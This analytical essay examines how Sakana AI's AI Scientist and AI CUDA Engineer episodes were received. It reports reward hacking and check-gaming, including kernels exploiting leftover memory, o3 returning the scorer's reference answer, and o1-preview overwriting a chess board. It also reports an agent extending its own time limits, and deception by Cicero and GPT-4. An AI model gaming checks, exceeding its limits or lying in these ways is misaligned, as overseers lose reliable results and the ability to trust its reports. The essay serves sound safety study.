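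In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Mowshowitz discussed the paper's limitations section under the heading "Nothing to See Here" and complained that the researchers seemed mostly pleased with what had happened. Mowshowitz also quoted Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The group predicted that nobody would find the bloopers funny once AI could spread across computers by itself. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, bet on still finding them funny, and Mowshowitz admitted to smiling and laughing while writing the post. The word "bloopers" is therefore weak evidence that Sakana didn't care, since people who cared a great deal were joking too.

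The safety researcher known as Davidad recalled a prediction by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Soares expected that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their computer's memory, come to think in terms of resources, and from there learn to seek power and to deceive. Davidad was somewhat reassured that agents which jump straight to deception are easier to catch, but added that this is only because they lack skill. This argument fits The AI Scientist poorly, because the model wrote plain-English explanations of both edits and there was little deception to catch.

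Sandberg, whose question about situational awareness Mowshowitz also quoted, wrote that it is reasonable to accept less safety when exploring what a system can do, as long as the risk is low, but that researchers may get used to working that way. This had already happened in computing, where engineers built for capability first and then found security very hard to add. Sandberg feared that unsafe defaults would last until a serious disaster, followed by an expensive repair.

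### Cheating system or careless company

Sakana itself described the kernel episode in AI safety terms. Halfacree added the company's statement to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* on 24 February 2025. In it, Sakana promised a revised paper that would cover "LLM reward hacking for CUDA kernel optimization" and warned that combining evolutionary search with language models can find ways to "trick the verification sandbox". Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated", according to Techmeme.

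Sakana's statement that the exploit allowed the system "to avoid checking for correctness" was wrong, or at least imprecise. In the documented case the check did run, but on PyTorch's own leftover answer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, went further and told readers that the system had in effect marked its own homework, although the kernel played no part in the check.

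Programmers who discussed the apology online mostly rejected the idea that the system had cheated. One thought it generous to blame the language model, since anyone who understood the chip should have known better than to believe the speedups. By Tri Dao's estimate, they exceeded what the hardware could do. Another mocked "novel exploits" as a grand name for kernels that filled the output with a constant and got past a weak test. That describes some of the kernels fairly, but the memory exploit was a different fault. A third said that a result that looks too good to be true is probably a bug, and that Sakana had released its results too quickly.

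Shane Gu's post, reproduced by Scrapbox, was also about the company. Gu noted that The AI Scientist had drawn criticism too, but thought the AI CUDA Engineer paper was worse and that it amounted to prompting other companies' models. Gu saw little hope for Sakana's products if the company couldn't manage basic evaluation, since Gu believed products need a hundred times as much care as research.

In this setting, "reward hacking" probably sounded like an excuse, because saying that the system cheated shifts attention away from the people who wrote or chose the test and then published a 150x result without running the kernel on its own. The episode can be described as both a bug and reward hacking, since the test had a fault and the search kept the programs that benefited from it. But anyone who wanted to hold Sakana responsible had a reason to call it a bug and drop the term that connected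 it to AI safety.

Sakana later changed its emphasis as well. In the abstract that replaced the launch post, Lange and colleagues write that "existing kernel generation benchmarks suffer from exploitable loopholes" and do not use the term "reward hacking". The criticism is correct about the contaminated tasks, which came from KernelBench, but the memory exploit was a fault in the checking code that Sakana ran. The company has not said who wrote that code. A reader who finds the page today would think Sakana had set out to repair other people's benchmarks.

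### How far safety writers took up the kernels

Clark's one-paragraph account may be the longest treatment of the exploit by someone close to AI safety. Clark called it a "blooper" early in the issue, then covered it under the label "Fun stuff – reward hacking" and described some of the kernels as bogus. In the "Why this matters" paragraph that follows, Clark turned to a different subject, predicting that at least one kernel made by AI-driven optimization would be in wide use by the end of 2025 and that such work would speed up AI development.

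Clark did present the kernels alongside an experiment with an obvious safety message. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had told several models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The models worked in a container that also held the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes ran a second copy of Stockfish to choose its moves, replaced its opponent in the game script, or overwrote the board. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers prompted them to.

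The AI CUDA Engineer also used o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the chess result carried over, most of the false kernels should have come from the reasoning models (o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini). If the false kernels were accidents, the models that write the buggiest code should have produced the most. Anyone with records of which model wrote each kernel could easily make this comparison, but apparently nobody outside Sakana asked for it.

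The kernels do not seem to have prompted a forum post comparable to Mowshowitz's on The AI Scientist. Safety writers were interested in reward hacking during this period, but they mostly used other examples. A forum post titled *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* calls for more safety researchers to work on the problem, cites training runs in which OpenAI and Anthropic had seen it, and predicts that more large-scale reinforcement learning will make it worse. That argument is about what models learn in training, and Sakana had not trained any models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, also explains reward hacking as something AI systems learn because modern machine learning reinforces behavior that scores well. A search that samples existing models and keeps mistakes that happen to score well is a borderline case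 under that definition.

This may be the best single explanation for the silence, though nobody has stated it. Someone worried about automated research would find a lot to concern them in the AI CUDA Engineer, but someone worried about what training does to models would find little.

### Explanations that fit both episodes

In both cases Sakana AI presented a remedy along with the problem. It offered sandboxing for the AI Scientist in the same section as the joke, and announced a more robust harness for the AI CUDA Engineer in the same post as the apology. A problem presented with a solution doesn't seem to need much more discussion. Neither remedy was as complete as it sounded. The AI Scientist's developers still described its sandboxing as minimal in 2026, and weak benchmark tasks were still doubling the average speedup in September 2025. But the record is fairly clear that people believed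 in the fixes, and that this shaped how the episodes were received.

The first half of Sandberg's worry applies to both episodes. Each time, the developers accepted a risk because it was small, and nothing forced them to stop. By contrast, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Sakana, however, knew about The AI Scientist's edits when it released the code, and advised users to sandbox it.

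Nobody showed that either system meant to deceive, and this seems to have mattered most to how people classified the kernels. Two METR reports come close to a natural experiment. In February 2025, METR reported its own case of the memory exploit as one of several problems with measuring kernel performance. In June, it described another fast kernel that returned an answer the scoring system had already computed. OpenAI's o3 had written this one, and METR used it as the first example in a post about reward hacking in the most advanced models.

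The two kernels achieved much the same thing in different ways. The first could have got its answer by requesting a block of memory in the ordinary way. The second traced back through the chain of Python functions that had called it, found where the scoring system kept the reference answer, and returned that. It also disabled CUDA synchronization, the mechanism by which a timer waits for the GPU to finish. Such code is hard to write by mistake. METR saw the two kernels four months apart on the same kind of task, and treated the first, apparently an accident, as a measurement problem and the second, apparently deliberate, as a safety problem. The comparison isn't clean, because o3 was a new and much stronger model and METR was evaluating the model itself.

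The lack of proven intent took longer to affect the discussion of The AI Scientist. The screenshots showed a first-person explanation for each edit, which made it easy for readers to imagine a motive, and both the jokes and the alarm depended on that imagined motive. Nostalgebraist then objected that the same words could have had more mundane explanations, which cooled the discussion.

The harm in both cases was also small and fell mainly on Sakana. A runaway script and a full disk took up some of the developers' time. The false kernels wasted the time of outsiders who tested them and may have misled anyone who used the archive, but no one reported an accident or a loss of money. People tend to call something a safety incident when a bystander gets hurt, and no bystander was hurt in either case.

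### Explanations that fit only the kernels

Damage to Sakana's credibility explains much of how it handled the kernel episode, but not how it handled the AI Scientist's edits. Sakana apologized to its readers for the kernel claims, and Ha had to give an interviewer a much lower range for the speedups. Gu questioned whether the company could be trusted to build anything. The AI Scientist's edits did no such damage, and Sakana chose to publicize them.

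The outsiders who found the fault were also checking a claim about a product. Main_horse and Beyer wanted to know whether the kernel was really 150 times faster, and Dao knew roughly how fast such a kernel could be. Once they had the kernel's actual speed, they had little left to investigate. It was nobody's job to find out why the search had produced the kernel or how many others were like it. A safety evaluator would have been more likely to ask, but the record of METR's February study suggests that even an evaluator might have stopped once it had a reliable measurement.

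### Explanations that fit only The AI Scientist

One reason the episodes caused little alarm in 2024 was that the models had poor situational awareness. The developers gave a similar reason in 2026, when they told Dharna and colleagues that "at current agent capabilities" such attempts are easy to spot and patch. But they also wondered what a "more Machiavellian and devious agent" might try.

The weakness of the models explains the response to the AI CUDA Engineer less well, because its models included some of the strongest reasoning systems on sale at the time. Some programmers argued that no current language model could write better kernels than experts, but they used this as a reason to disbelieve the speedups, not as a reason to think the exploits were harmless.

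Sakana used the word "bloopers" in its launch post for the AI Scientist, before there was any alarm to debunk, so nostalgebraist's later comment, which partly debunked the alarm, can't explain that choice. The comment may explain why the story didn't grow afterwards. It might also have made safety writers wary of Sakana's next odd result, six months later, but I've found no safety writer who gave that as a reason.

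### What a collection of incidents kept and left out

Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and others had been circulating a collection of surprising results from evolutionary algorithms since 2018. Lu and colleagues cite it in their one sentence on safety, and Clune is a coauthor of both papers. In their call for new stories, Dharna and colleagues mention that AI safety courses had put the older collection on their reading lists. But it covered only evolutionary algorithms, and stories from the rest of machine learning mostly passed from person to person, so nobody knew how accurate they were. The lack of a wider collection could explain why a case faded from view, but not how people first reacted to either episode, since Sakana published both itself.

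The wider collection appeared in August 2026, with Cong Lu and Clune, both co-creators of The AI Scientist, among its compilers. It treated the episode, previously a blooper, as a lesson. Dharna and colleagues introduce the case by asking how soon an AI that does research will start looking for shortcuts in the infrastructure meant to constrain it. Later, when discussing systems that optimize against their own oversight, they write that a model can "explicitly lie or cheat to achieve its goals" and cite The AI Scientist giving itself more time as one example.

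The other examples are much stronger because both systems told someone something false, whereas the AI Scientist changed a number in a file it had permission to edit and wrote down that it was doing so. Cicero, an AI that played the negotiation game Diplomacy, sometimes went silent when an honest reply would have revealed its plan to betray an ally, then apologized and falsely claimed to have missed the messages. In a safety test, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

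Dharna and colleagues correct the GPT-4 story, pointing out that press reports exaggerated it, that researchers had suggested hiring a worker, and that a person had carried out the model's actions on the web. Their account of The AI Scientist makes no comparable correction and omits nostalgebraist's objections. The episode has therefore entered the safety literature in roughly the form that critics had disputed two years earlier, this time based on the account of the system's developers.

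The AI CUDA Engineer is not among Dharna and colleagues' 26 anecdotes, though it would have qualified. They mostly left out staged tests of misbehavior and looked for surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, as the false kernels did. They included FunSearch, which exploited its evaluator in a similar way. Ten of the anecdotes draw on the public record, so a case did not need a new firsthand account to be included. Dharna and colleagues thank David Ha for contributing, but the story they take from him concerns a 2018 project in which an agent exploited blind spots in a learned simulation.

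Dharna and colleagues don't explain the omission. They gathered stories through their own networks and an open call, and perhaps nobody sent in the one about the kernels. People are also less likely to submit stories that embarrass them, and The AI Scientist's developers had never been embarrassed by theirs. The kernel case would have been the easier of the two to verify, because outsiders ran the code and posted their results. Much of that evidence is now in scattered posts on X. Dharna and colleagues have set up a public repository for further anecdotes, so anyone can still submit the kernel story.
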